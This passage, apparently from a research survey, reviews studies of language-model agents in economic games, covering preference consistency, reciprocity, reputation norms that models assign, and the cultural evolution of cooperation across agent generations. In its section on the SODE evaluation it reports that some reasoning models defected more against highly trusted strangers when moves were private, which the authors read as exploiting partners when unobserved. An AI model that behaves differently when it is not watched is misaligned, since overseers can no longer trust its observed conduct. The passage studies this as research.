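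A coherent ranking also does not guarantee coherent amounts. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for various items. If a model estimates $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that the person would pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. The models' numbers did not fit any single utility function. The models were judging someone else's preferences, but the result is a reason for caution about any method that treats a model's numbers as exact. The weights $\rho$ and $\sigma$ depend on amounts as well as rankings, because they measure how many points an agent would give up.

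### The same trade-off in a different task

In an early test of transfer, Leng and Yuan gave their three models more realistic jobs. In one, the model represented a brand and set an influencer's commission. All three models offered more to influencers who had praised the brand's products and less to those who had criticised them, so direct reciprocity transferred from the dictator game. Reactions to how the influencer had treated others transferred less well. In the dictator game, Llama 3 70B was more helpful to partners who had helped others, but as a brand it raised the commission of influencers who had criticised other brands. These choices may be consistent, because a brand can benefit when an influencer criticises its competitors. Failures to transfer are hard to interpret because two tasks rarely involve exactly the same trade-off.

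Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, tested whether differences between models hold across several versions of one task. They placed 225 agents in a city of nine blocks, each with room for 50. Agents are most satisfied when their block is half full, and they prefer a block slightly too full to one slightly too empty. If $d$ is the share of places taken in an agent's block, its satisfaction is $2d$ up to $d = 0.5$ and $1.5 - d$ above that.

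Suppose one block has 20 residents, each with a satisfaction of 0.8, and another has 30, each with a satisfaction of 0.9. An agent that moves from the emptier block to the fuller one raises its satisfaction from 0.8 to 0.88, but everyone else in both blocks loses a little, and total satisfaction falls by 1.28. A move in the other direction lowers the mover's satisfaction from 0.9 to 0.84 but raises the total by 1.32.

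The prompts came in three versions. The first did not mention other agents, the second explained that others were making similar decisions, and the third told the agent to consider how its move might influence them. Some runs also had a message board where agents could post and like anonymous messages. Li and colleagues divide the models into two types. "Adaptive egoists", such as o1-mini and o3-mini, put their own satisfaction first by default but became significantly more altruistic with a message board. "Altruistic optimizers", such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, consistently favoured total satisfaction, even when this lowered their own.

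Li and colleagues attribute this difference to the models' inherent tendencies. Every model got the same instructions, so the difference does come from the models. But the prompts told agents to consider the city's total satisfaction as well as their own, so some of the apparent altruism may be instruction-following. Some may also be foresight, since everyone reaches the maximum satisfaction of 1 when all nine blocks have 25 residents, and an agent could accept a small loss now because it expects to benefit once the city is balanced. All six models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

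The most thorough test of transfer uses models from 2026. Abels and colleagues (whose utility function is described in the previous section) gave three mid-sized models 15 standard choice tasks and three social dilemmas. The dilemmas were a public goods game, a game in which players pay to reduce the risk of a shared loss, and a game in which they draw on a common stock that can run out. Each dilemma had 500 scenarios that varied in payoffs, partners and number of rounds, from one to five. The researchers ran 100 of these scenarios ten times each to separate random variation from real differences.

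As the previous section reported, preferences from the standard tasks did not consistently predict behaviour in the dilemmas. But a model fitted to an agent's behaviour in one dilemma helped predict its choices in the other two. A simple habit of naming high numbers can't explain this, because a high number means contributing more in the first two dilemmas and taking more in the third. The result may still not reflect preferences alone, since the fitted models also include features such as short-sighted planning. The three dilemmas also have a similar format, with repeated choices from 0 to 10 and a partner whose rule the agent knows.

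Abels and colleagues also gave the agents 24 personas with different priorities, such as their own payoff, equality or the environment. The agents' choices broadly matched these priorities, but how closely depended on the priority, the model and the game. Researchers therefore need to retest a persona that works in one game before using it in another.

### Can an agent acquire a preference through experience?

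People who have been cheated often become less generous, even towards strangers. A language model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change while it plays a game, so if the earlier rounds are deleted from its prompt, it will act as it did before them. While a record of bad treatment remains in the prompt, it may change the agent's behaviour in general, as a new preference would, or only towards the people and tasks in the record.

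Zhou and colleagues used a simulation called ProSim to study unfair treatment. On the first day, agents rated their willingness to donate or volunteer on a seven-point scale. On the second day, the prompt included their first-day answers and described something unfair that had happened the day before. In one version, the agent and another volunteer had done the same work, but only the other volunteer had received the promised allowance. In another, an agent with a low income had to donate the same amount as much richer people.

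In GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, willingness to volunteer fell by 25% to 32% after the missing allowance, and willingness to donate fell by 19% to 23% after the unfair demand. In the published version of the work, *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents Under Policy-Induced Inequities*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) also conclude that unfair policies make agents less willing to help.

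These results do not establish that the agents acquired a new preference. ProSim measured how unpaid volunteering affected later volunteering, and how an unfair donation affected later donating. An agent that doesn't expect to get its allowance next time has a reason to volunteer less, even if it cares about others as much as before. A better test would be whether the unpaid volunteer also became less willing to help a stranger with something unrelated.

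Zhou and colleagues also report that the effect spreads. They connected 104 GPT-4o agents in a network and treated 20% of them unfairly at the start. By the tenth of 30 rounds, most agents gave higher ratings of unfairness, and willingness to help had fallen across the network. But the agents received the news in a sentence saying that close teammates had refused to donate or volunteer again after unfair treatment. That sentence includes an example of refusing as well as a complaint, so the agents may have copied the refusal, much as agents in the Music Lab followed recommendations. Each agent also saw its own decisions from the past seven days. Kumaran and colleagues found that models tend to stick to earlier answers they can see, so this could have kept willingness to help low once it had fallen.

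Chen's 2026 experiments with labelled groups come closer to testing for general change, because the effect of mistreatment extended to group members who had done nothing wrong. But the effect still depended on a log in the prompt.

Prompt length alone does not change preferences. Mazeika and colleagues placed their questions after increasing amounts of text from software engineering tasks, and the utilities they checked barely changed. This suggests that what matters is the content of an agent's history, not how long it has been working. A saved memory of one bad encounter can therefore keep affecting an agent for as long as the agent can read it.

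### What training changes

Further training changes a model's weights, so its effects remain even without a prompt. Mazeika and colleagues tried to replace the preferences of Llama 3.1 8B with those of a citizens' assembly. They simulated the assembly with a larger Llama model, which answered each question as six citizens with profiles based on US census data. They trained the smaller model on 10,196 of these questions to match its probabilities of answering "A" or "B" to the citizens' votes.

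After retraining, the model's agreement with the majority on 2,550 new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias decreased. But its new preferences predicted less than a third of its answers to open questions. It named the option with its highest utility 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before retraining.

This training used direct questions about preferences. Training a model on the points it wins in games would instead reinforce any choice that earns more points. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, that could make a model more cooperative without making it put more weight on its partner's payoff. To check whether that weight had changed, researchers would have to test the trained model in a dictator game, where being generous never earns it anything.

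## Do agents help those who have helped others, and how do they judge reputation?

In a dictator game, nobody repays an agent's generosity. But if other players can see who gave and who refused, they may help a generous player they have never met. Theorists have worked out when such a system keeps people giving and when it collapses. Their results help in judging how language models assign reputations and act on them.

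### When a good reputation pays

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed the simplest assessment norm, image scoring, in 1998. Giving raises a player's score and refusing lowers it, whoever the recipient was. Discriminators are players who give only to recipients with a high enough score. The argument is easiest to follow if scores are either good or bad.

In the donation game, giving pays when $pb > c$, where $p$ is the increase in the donor's chance of receiving a later gift. Suppose everyone is a discriminator, and gives unless they know that the recipient's score is bad. A defector then misses a gift only when the donor knows its score. If donors know the score with probability $q$, then $p = q$, and giving is the better policy when

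$$qb > c.$$

With $b=4$ and $c=2$, donors must know the recipient's score more than half the time. With $c=3$, this rises to more than three-quarters of the time. This is demanding in a large society, where people often know nothing about those they meet. Nakamura and Masuda (2011) add in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* that the observers who assign reputations may also lack information.

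### How generous players can undermine the system

Discriminators keep defectors out by refusing to help them. When there are no defectors, discriminators help every time and earn the same as unconditional helpers, so the number of unconditional helpers can grow by chance. If a share $z$ of the population are discriminators and the rest are unconditional helpers, a lone defector is refused help with probability $zq$. Defecting then earns less than helping only if $zqb > c$. With $b=4$, $c=2$ and $q=0.8$, more than 62.5% of players must be discriminators. Below that share, defectors earn more than anyone else and spread.

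Image scoring also penalises players who refuse to help defectors. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* describes the resulting dilemma, in which refusing a defector damages a player's own score but helping one weakens the discrimination that cooperation depends on. A player who always helps keeps a perfect score and leaves others to refuse defectors. Theorists call this second-order free riding, because the player gives help but does nothing to hold back ordinary free riders, who take help without giving any.

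Mistakes make the problem worse, because a single one can set off a chain of refusals among people who all wanted to cooperate. Suppose Ana means to help someone but fails, and her score turns bad. Ben then refuses to help Ana, so his score turns bad as well, and Cara refuses to help Ben.

The usual remedy is to treat some refusals as justified punishment. An assessment norm can do this if it depends on the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's action. The table shows the reputation a donor earns under image scoring and three such norms.

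| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave to a good recipient | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good recipient | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Gave to a bad recipient | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |

Under simple standing and stern judging, Ben keeps his good reputation when he refuses Ana, so the chain of bad reputations stops with her. Stern judging also gives a bad reputation to anyone who helps her. Shunning gives a bad reputation to everyone who meets a recipient with a bad reputation, whether or not they help. This removes the unconditional helper's advantage but spreads bad reputations.

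*The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* finds that, in the long run, a population of helpers and discriminators under image scoring drifts until defectors take over. Under the other three norms, discriminators earn more than unconditional helpers, who die out. The population ends up with only discriminators or only defectors, depending on its starting mix, so justified punishment makes lasting cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

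Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa later searched systematically for norms that survive errors, and their search included norms that also depend on the donor's earlier reputation. They found eight, now called the "leading eight". Under all eight, a good donor should help a good recipient and refuse to help a bad one.

### Does GPT-4 pass a gift on?

Leng and Yuan tested upstream reciprocity in GPT-4 with a game that Dufwenberg and colleagues had run with people in 2001. Two players, A and A′, start with 10 points each. A may send some to B, and A′ may send some to B′. The experimenter triples these gifts, but not the points that B sends later. In the direct version, B decides how much to send back to A. In the upstream version, B decides how much to send to A′, who gave B nothing. GPT-4 played only the second movers, and the gifts they received were drawn at random.

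GPT-4 sent on about half of what it had received in both versions, whereas people had given slightly less to the stranger than to their benefactor. When Leng and Yuan sorted the reasons GPT-4 wrote, fairness came up most often, along with trust or reciprocity. They contrast this with theories that explain upstream reciprocity by gratitude. They suspect that the people who helped train the model rewarded fair answers.

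The result does not show that receiving a gift made GPT-4 generous, because an agent that halves any sum it holds would produce the same two graphs. Many models split money equally in dictator games, where nobody has given them anything. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to compare agents who received 15 points from another player with agents who got the same number by luck.

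GPT-4 also did not equalise final earnings, despite the appeals to fairness. If A sends 5 of its 10 points, it keeps 5 and B receives 15. Returning 5 would leave both with 10, whereas returning half leaves A with 12.5 and B with 7.5. GPT-4 seems to have divided the gift equally and ignored what the other player already had.

### Does it reward those who gave?

To test downstream reciprocity, Leng and Yuan followed Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski's 2000 experiment on image scoring. Ten GPT-4 agents played six rounds, alternating between donor and recipient. Each gift gave the recipient 4 Swiss francs and cost the donor 1 to 4. The agents were anonymous, and Leng and Yuan told them in the prompt that they would not meet the same partner again.

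Agents gave more often to recipients with higher image scores, which were positive for those who had given more often than they had refused. Recipients with a score of zero got help half the time. Donors gave well over 90% of the time when the cost was a quarter or half of the benefit, about 50% of the time when it was three-quarters, and rarely when it equalled the benefit.

Leng and Yuan report a single curve for games with different costs, so differences in cost could explain some or all of GPT-4's apparent attention to the image score. Suppose that agents ignore scores and give 95% of the time in low-cost games and 5% of the time in an equal number of high-cost games. Nearly all recipients with high scores would then be in low-cost games, and nearly all those with low scores would be in high-cost games. In the pooled results, recipients who had given twice would get help about 95% of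 the time, those who had refused twice about 5%, and those with a score of zero 50%. Comparing recipients within games of the same cost would show whether agents respond to the score itself.

Concern for the donor's own reputation does not fully explain the giving either. With the cost of giving fixed at 2 francs, agents that started with 13 francs almost always gave, in every round. A gift in the last round cannot earn later help, so if the agents knew when the game would end, they had no reason to protect their reputation in that round. Agents that started with only 4 francs gave 60% of the time, which suggests that what they could afford also mattered.

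The October 2024 revision avoids the problem of pooled costs because Leng and Yuan decided how Person A had treated Person B. As with direct reciprocity, they measured how often the agent chose the option that was better for A, which either lowered the agent's own payoff or left it unchanged. They compared the rate after A had helped B with the rate after A had harmed B.

As with direct reciprocity, every model except Mistral 7B helped A more often if A had been helpful, and the two GPT models reacted most strongly. Nobody would later see the agent's choice, so improving its own reputation could not have been the reason.

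Several of these models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B, reacted about as strongly to how A had treated someone else as to how A had treated them. People typically care more about what others have done to them. Leng and Yuan suggest that training does not lead models to prioritize actions that involve them. The scripted game may also contribute, because the agent only reads a sentence about lost points, whether A harmed the agent or a third party.

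### Reputation in newer, smaller models

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five later models in *SODE*, all small (7 to 12 billion parameters) and with open weights. Three are reasoning models (Qwen3 8B, a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo 3 7B Think), and two are chat models (Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B).

Each agent played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a stranger. The prompt gave the stranger's public score, from −5 to +5, and a matching list of recent moves, with each cooperation counted as +1 and each defection as −1. In half of the 1,000 trials, the prompt stated that the agent's own move would go on a public record visible to future opponents. In the other half, the move was anonymous. Because there was only one round, the agent could not react to anything the stranger had done to it.

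Jung and colleagues calculated a reputation gradient, which is the cooperation rate with strangers who scored between +3 and +5 minus the rate with those who scored between −5 and −3. They also calculated an observability effect, which is the cooperation rate when moves were public minus the rate when they were private.

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation gradient | 53.2 points | 37.2 points |
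| Observability effect | 11.6 points | 3.9 points |
| Cooperation with no information about the stranger | 60% | 20% |

Both groups cooperated more with strangers who had good scores, and the reasoning models were more selective. The last row is much less reliable because only ten trials in the set had no score, and all ten used the same instructions.

The gradient may not be pure downstream reciprocity. In a donation game, the recipient has no move, so a donor who favours good recipients is responding to their past. In the prisoner's dilemma, the stranger also moves, and a good score is also evidence that the stranger will cooperate this time. An agent that tries to match its opponent's expected move would show the same gradient, though it would not be maximising its points, because defecting always earns more in a single round.

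The effect of publicity is easier to interpret because it concerns the agent's own reputation. It is small, and for the chat models it sometimes reversed. In private, the reasoning models defected more often against strangers with the top score of +5 than against those with +4. Jung and colleagues read this as a tendency to exploit very trustworthy partners when no one is watching, but a dip in cooperation at one of eleven scores could also be chance.

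In another part of the evaluation, agents played 30 rounds against partners that followed either a generous or an extortionate strategy. Reasoning models cooperated 29 points more often with the generous partners, though OLMo hardly distinguished between the two. Chat models cooperated 3 points less often with the generous partners, even though they had responded clearly to a stranger's score. Apparently they could use a reputation that someone else had summarised, but could not use 30 rounds of their own experience to adjust how they treated each partner.

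### What earns a good reputation?

Someone has to assign the scores that these agents act on, and people may increasingly leave such judgements to language models. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, measured which assessment norm each of 21 models applies. Their method has four steps:

1. They wrote short cases in which one person helps or refuses to help another. The prompt states whether the model previously thought the recipient was good or bad. Combining five templates, 16 names and nine contexts, such as a request for money, gave 43,200 prompts. Each of the four situations in the table of norms above had 10,800.
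2. They asked each model for its opinion of the donor, with "good" and "bad" as the only permitted answers, at temperature 0.
3. They counted "good" as 1 and "bad" as 0 and averaged the answers for each situation. The four averages are the model's norm.
4. They simulated a population in which everyone adopts that norm, and measured how often people helped one another in the long run.

The models mostly agreed on how to judge a donor when the recipient was good. All but two called a donor who helped a good recipient "good" every time, and all but the old Llama 2 7B usually called a donor who refused to help one "bad". They disagreed when the recipient was bad, and the table shows how often some of them called the donor good in those cases.

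| Model | Refused a good recipient | Gave to a bad recipient | Refused a bad recipient | Resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.0% | 100.0% | 3.0% | Image scoring |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.4% | 95.6% | 13.5% | Image scoring |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.5% | 99.6% | 62.1% | Image scoring and simple standing |
| GPT-4o | 19.7% | 99.7% | 68.5% | Image scoring and simple standing |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.5% | 62.0% | 69.9% | No clear norm |
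| Grok 2 | 0.0% | 72.3% | 50.6% | No clear norm |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.0% | 46.1% | 0.7% | Shunning and image scoring |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.2% | 26.5% | 82.6% | Stern judging |
| Llama 2 7B | 84.9% | 100.0% | 83.5% | Nearly everyone is good |

In most model families, newer and larger versions moved from image scoring towards simple standing, taking more account of who the recipient was. But the two Claude models differ greatly, and the four Llama models in the study each follow a different pattern.

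The models' judgments varied a lot around these averages. Changing the names in a case shifted the results by up to nearly 10%. For example, the models were more lenient when a woman refused to help a man than when a man refused to help a woman. Context had a larger effect. The models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient when the prompt named a concrete need and stated the cost and benefit of helping than when it was vague. Some models also often failed to give a usable answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly declined to give a verdict when the donor had refused to help or when the prompt did not state the costs, so its averages cover only the cases it judged.

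### Would these norms keep people cooperating?

The simulated population had 100 people playing the donation game, with a benefit five times the cost. Each person always helped, never helped, or helped only those with a good reputation. From time to time, one person compared earnings with another and copied the other's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is how much more the other person earned and $\beta$ is the strength of selection. At the value Pires and colleagues used, $\beta=1$, a person copies someone who earns one point more 73% of the time. They also included occasional random changes of strategy, and a 1% chance of error both in giving and in remembering reputations.

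When everyone shared the same opinion of each person, about 96% of interactions led to a gift under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Most of the language models' norms lie between image scoring and simple standing, so they would lead to cooperation in roughly 50% to 75% of interactions. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to the maximum.

The four averages show why the norms differ. Let $r$ be the share of recipients with a good reputation, and let $d_{GC}$, $d_{GD}$, $d_{BC}$ and $d_{BD}$ be the chances that a donor earns a good reputation, where the first letter gives the recipient's reputation and the second shows whether the donor cooperated (C) or defected (D). Leaving errors aside, a discriminator earns a good reputation more often than a defector by

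$$r\,(d_{GC}-d_{GD}),$$

because the two act differently only towards good recipients. A discriminator and an unconditional helper act differently only towards bad ones, so the discriminator's advantage over the helper is

$$(1-r)(d_{BD}-d_{BC}).$$

This second quantity is positive under stern judging, zero under simple standing and negative under image scoring. Of the 21 models, only Llama 3.3 70B and, by a small margin, Gemini 1.5 Pro have a positive value. With the other 19, people who help everyone get a better reputation than people who refuse defectors. Those who refuse keep what they would have given, which can make up for a small disadvantage in reputation, but these models still partly reward second-order free riding (helping everyone, including defectors).

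The first expression explains why GPT-4o did badly in the simulation even though it treats bad recipients much as simple standing does. GPT-4o approved of almost a fifth of refusals to help good people. If half of all recipients have a bad reputation, someone who never gives would get a good reputation from GPT-4o 44% of the time, compared with 7% from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gemini 2.0 Flash has a similar problem. Llama 2 7B approves of nearly everything, and cooperation under its norm collapsed completely.

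The ranking changes when people keep their own private opinions. Suppose two observers disagree about whether Ana is good, and Ben refuses to help her. Under stern judging, one observer now thinks Ben is bad and the other thinks he is good, so they disagree about him too. Under image scoring, their opinions of Ana don't matter, so they judge Ben the same way. In the simulations with private opinions, cooperation fell to almost zero under Llama 3.3 70B's norm but remained moderate under Claude 3.5 Haiku's. Gossip can make observers agree again. A later section describes *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, which tests this with LLM agents.

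No language model plays the donation game in this study. Pires and colleagues assume that everyone consults the same model and always adopts its verdict. They also keep the norm fixed, although norms can change as agents pass strategies to their successors. The simulation is therefore best read as a comparison of the norms, not a forecast of what would happen if people asked chatbots about their neighbours.

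### Can a prompt change the norm?

Pires and colleagues added one of four instructions to the prompts for four of the models. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of times the model called a donor good for giving to a bad recipient, followed by the percentage for refusing to give to one.

| Added instruction | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Phi-4 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 / 70 | 100 / 53 | 61 / 1 | 100 / 21 |
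| Consider what you would have done as the donor | 61 / 68 | 100 / 84 | 31 / 0 | 100 / 14 |
| The goal is to maximise cooperation | 87 / 44 | 100 / 48 | 83 / 0 | 100 / 15 |
| Consider whether your opinion rewards cooperation | 64 / 30 | 100 / 37 | 32 / 0 | 100 / 15 |
| Consider what would happen if everyone judged this way | 47 / 43 | 100 / 47 | 1 / 0 | 100 / 15 |

The two instructions that mention a goal had the most consistent effects. Asking models to maximise cooperation moved them towards image scoring, and asking whether their opinion rewarded cooperation made them harsher on refusals. The effects of the other two instructions varied by model. Asking models to imagine themselves as the donor made Phi-4 more tolerant of refusals but made Llama 3.1 8B harsher on donors who gave. When the prompt asked Llama 3.1 8B to imagine everyone judging as it did, it rated almost every donor bad,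 including 98% of those who had helped a good recipient.

When told to maximise cooperation, Gemini 1.5 Pro approved of more gifts and fewer refusals, which brought its judgements closer to image scoring. In the same study's simulations, image scoring produces less cooperation than simple standing or stern judging when reputations are public, and more only when they are private. The instruction can therefore defeat its purpose, so a user would have to know how information spreads before choosing it, or else name the norm directly.

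### How newer models judge people in groups

All 21 of those models date from early 2025 or before. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in a three-person public goods game. Each player puts either one point or nothing into a shared pot, which is multiplied by a factor $R$ between 1 and 3 and split equally among all three. If $R=2$, a player who contributes loses a third of a point overall, and each of the other two gains two-thirds of a point. The equal split means that a player can't help a co-player with a good reputation without also helping one with a bad reputation in the same group.

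Wei and colleagues first worked out which norms keep cooperation stable in this game. Under the most robust ones, a player should contribute if both co-players are good, and a good player should hold back if exactly one co-player is bad. This rule fixes five of a norm's 12 entries and leaves seven free, so $2^7 = 128$ norms follow it. Holding back when only one co-player is bad stops free riders before they can spread. Once free riders are rare, groups with two bad players hardly ever occur, so it makes little difference how the norm treats such groups.

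The researchers then asked the two models whether they approved of an action in each situation, 50 times per situation. They labelled the actions X and Y so that words like "defect" could not influence the answer. When given only a description of the game, both models approved of contributing and disapproved of holding back in almost every case, which is close to the image scoring rule.

This seems to go against the trend towards simple standing that Pires and colleagues found in newer models. The prompts may explain the difference, because Wei and colleagues described the payoffs, and Pires's study found that models tolerate refusals less when the prompt states the costs and benefits. Holding back in a group also hurts any good co-player, which gives a judge another reason to disapprove.

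Two longer prompts changed the models' verdicts. One explained what the leading eight norms have in common. The other asked for a norm that sustains cooperation and resists free riding, and added that defecting can sometimes be acceptable. Both models then approved less of helping bad players and more of refusing them, especially when both co-players were bad. When only one was bad, they approved of withholding help in a minority of cases. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are too forgiving to protect cooperation from free riders.

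Whether that is a fault depends on what the model is for. In one of the cases that Pires and colleagues used, a person with a bad reputation needs money to eat. Stern judging would give a bad reputation to anyone who paid for the meal. A reputation system for traders may need that severity, but many people would not want it from a chatbot they ask about a friend.

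## Can agents hand cooperative strategies on to their successors?

Pires and colleagues kept the assessment norm fixed in their simulations. In real societies, newcomers adopt and alter the habits of those already there, so cooperation can grow or decay over generations. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes tested whether this happens among language models in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, posted in December 2024. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, so their results are now dated, but the method still matters.

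### A donation game with generations

Each society has 12 agents, all running on the same model, and each agent starts with 10 units of a resource. Before play begins, every agent writes down its strategy in one sentence. The game lasts 12 rounds. In each round, six agents are donors and six are recipients, and they swap roles for the next round. A donor can give up any amount of its resource, and the recipient gets twice that amount.

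The donor sees its own strategy, both players' holdings and a record of up to three past gifts. If the recipient is A, the record shows the share of its holdings that A gave to B in the previous round, the share B gave to C the round before, and the share C gave to D the round before that. Vallinder and Hughes wanted to give agents only the information they needed to develop a norm of justified punishment, described in the previous section.

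The agents do not know how many rounds there will be, so they can't plan to stop giving in the last one. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), by contrast, tells agents the exact number of rounds in its finite games. A later section covers the objection that cooperation is not an equilibrium in those games.

After the last round, the six richest agents survive and the other six drop out. Recipients in the last round have an advantage, so each generation plays the game twice with the roles reversed, and the average score decides who survives. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and are told to modify this advice into a strategy of their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran five societies per model, each for ten generations, at a temperature of 0.8.

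They state that no agent meets the same partner twice, which would rule out direct reciprocity. This can't be literally true, because 12 agents form only 66 different pairs and 12 rounds require 72 meetings. The repeat meetings probably make little difference, since the prompt shows a donor only the recipient's latest gift and not what the recipient once did for the donor.

### How gifts turn into wealth

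Vallinder and Hughes measure cooperation by the average holding at the end of the game. The maximum is 30,720 units, which a society reaches if every donor always gives everything. In the first round, each donor gives away its 10 units and each recipient ends up with 30, so the average is 15. From then on, the donors in each round hold all the wealth, and it doubles when they give it away. After eleven doublings, the average is $15 \times 2^{11} = 30{,}720$.

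More generally, suppose every donor gives a share $s$ of its holdings. If each donor has $D$ units before a round and each recipient has $R$, the next round's donors and recipients will have

$$D' = R + 2sD \qquad\text{and}\qquad R' = (1-s)D.$$

Applying this 12 times, starting from 10 units each, gives the following averages.

| Share that every donor gives | Average holding after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
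| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 44% | 238 |
| 54% | 554 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Final wealth therefore greatly exaggerates differences in generosity. A society that gives 54% ends up more than twice as rich as one that gives 44%. In the 2025 conference version of *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, the charts of individual runs extend to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. Steady giving of about 80%, 55% and 20% would reach those levels.

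### What happened over ten generations

Claude societies became richer on average from one generation to the next, Gemini societies hardly changed, and GPT-4o societies became slightly poorer. All five GPT-4o runs declined, and several Gemini runs improved for a while and then collapsed. In the best run of each model, the average share agents gave rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o.

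Two of the five Claude societies never became cooperative. Their first generations gave 44% and 47% on average, while those of the three successful societies gave 50%, 53% and 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society whose initial giving is below some threshold is bound to end in mutual defection. Five runs are weak evidence for this, because even if initial giving made no difference, the two failures would have the two lowest starting levels one time in ten. A supplement charts ten more Claude runs, which would have allowed a better test if it had listed their initial giving.

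A threshold is plausible, though, given how the game works. Suppose a donor with holdings $W$ gives one percentage point more than it otherwise would, which costs it $0.01W$. In the next round it is the recipient, and its new partner has holdings $V$. If the partner gives $k$ extra points for each extra point on the record, the agent gains $2k \times 0.01V$. Ignoring that its gift also enriches a rival, the agent comes out ahead if

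$$k > \frac{W}{2V}.$$

When everyone gives half, $V$ is about 1.37 times $W$ after the first few rounds, so $k$ must be above 0.37 for generous agents to do better. Vallinder and Hughes print a first-generation Claude strategy that gives the average of the three gifts on the record. The recipient's own gift counts for a third of that average, so $k$ is 0.33 and stingy agents do slightly better. In a tenth-generation Claude strategy, the recipient's gift has a weight of 76%, and generous agents do much better.

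The required $k$ also falls as a society becomes more generous, because the next donor is then richer. At 80% giving it is 0.29, so even the simple averaging strategy would reward generosity. That strategy starts to do so when average giving reaches 62.5%, whereas the Claude runs separated at 50%, so the calculation supports a threshold but not that figure.

The printed strategies also show why GPT-4o societies stayed poor. One tenth-generation GPT-4o agent starts by giving 6%, gives more if somebody on the record gave over 50%, and never gives more than 42%. If every agent followed this strategy, nobody would give enough to trigger an increase. If they all followed the tenth-generation Claude strategy instead, they would start at 62% and reach its cap of 89% within about four rounds.

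### Punishment, shorter records and other multipliers

In a second version of the game, a donor could instead spend $x$ units to destroy $2x$ of the recipient's units. The prompt warned agents that others might punish them too. Average wealth rose for Claude, fell substantially for Gemini and changed little for GPT-4o. Gemini agents punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%.

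Claude hardly ever punished, although Vallinder and Hughes conclude that it made good use of punishment. Its rate of 0.06% amounts to about four punishments in 7,200 encounters (five runs of ten generations, with two games of 12 rounds per generation and six encounters per round). If the option to punish helped Claude, it must have done so through the threat of punishment or by prompting agents to write different strategies. The higher average could also be chance, since Claude's societies varied greatly both with and without the option.

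Changing the multiplier on gifts from 2 to 1.5 or 3 did not change the overall pattern for any model. Shortening the record to one gift made Claude's improvement smaller and eliminated Gemini's. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a longer record may allow agents to use more complex norms, or may simply give them more information about how generous the society is.

The tenth-generation Claude strategy fits the simpler reason better. If A gave at least 24%, the strategy adds 19% of B's gift to its own gift to A. A therefore gets more for giving 30% to a generous B than for giving 30% to a stingy B, even though only a stingy B would justify holding back. If A gave less than 24%, the strategy ignores B's gift, so it treats justified and unjustified refusals alike. Another Claude strategy in the supplement gives 8 points less if gifts on the record have been getting smaller, which comes closer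 to punishing unjustified refusals.

### Selection, learning or drift?

Vallinder and Hughes describe their experiment as cultural evolution, in which successful strategies survive and spread. But average giving can rise in other ways. Let $M$ be the average share given by all 12 agents in one generation, $S$ the average among the six survivors, and $N$ the average among the six newcomers. If the survivors keep giving at the same rate, the change from one generation to the next is

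$$\frac{S+N}{2} - M = (S-M) + \frac{N-S}{2}.$$

The term $S-M$ measures selection, which raises giving if generous agents are more likely to survive. The rest of the change comes from differences between the newcomers and the survivors who advised them. For example, if the original 12 agents give 50% on average, the survivors among them 52% and the newcomers 56%, average giving rises by 4 points, and selection accounts for half of that.

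Newcomers can learn to be more generous than survivors. They see the survivors' scores and can work out that a society gets richer if its members give more. *Language and Experience* (2025) shows that advice can improve results without any selection. In each of ten generations, a single agent played a video game for two lives and then wrote advice for its successor. Performance improved in every game that the first generation had not already mastered, though in two of them it sometimes got worse again. One of those two games had two workable strategies, but the messages described only one.

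A model may also tend to make strategies more generous whenever it rewrites them, whether or not generous strategies do better. This is called a mutation bias. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) studied texts that language models rewrote repeatedly, and measured the point towards which the texts converged, called an attractor, and how strongly it attracted them. Suppose each rewriting closes a tenth of the gap between the current level of giving and an attractor at 90%. A chain of strategies that starts at 50% will reach about 75% after nine rewritings, even if the surviving strategies are chosen at random.

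*Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) proves a related result for a class of simple games. If random strategy changes are unbiased, players cooperate most of the time only when cooperating gives the higher payoff. If the changes are biased strongly enough towards cooperation, players can mostly cooperate even when defecting gives the higher payoff. A cooperative population is therefore not enough to show that selection favoured cooperation.

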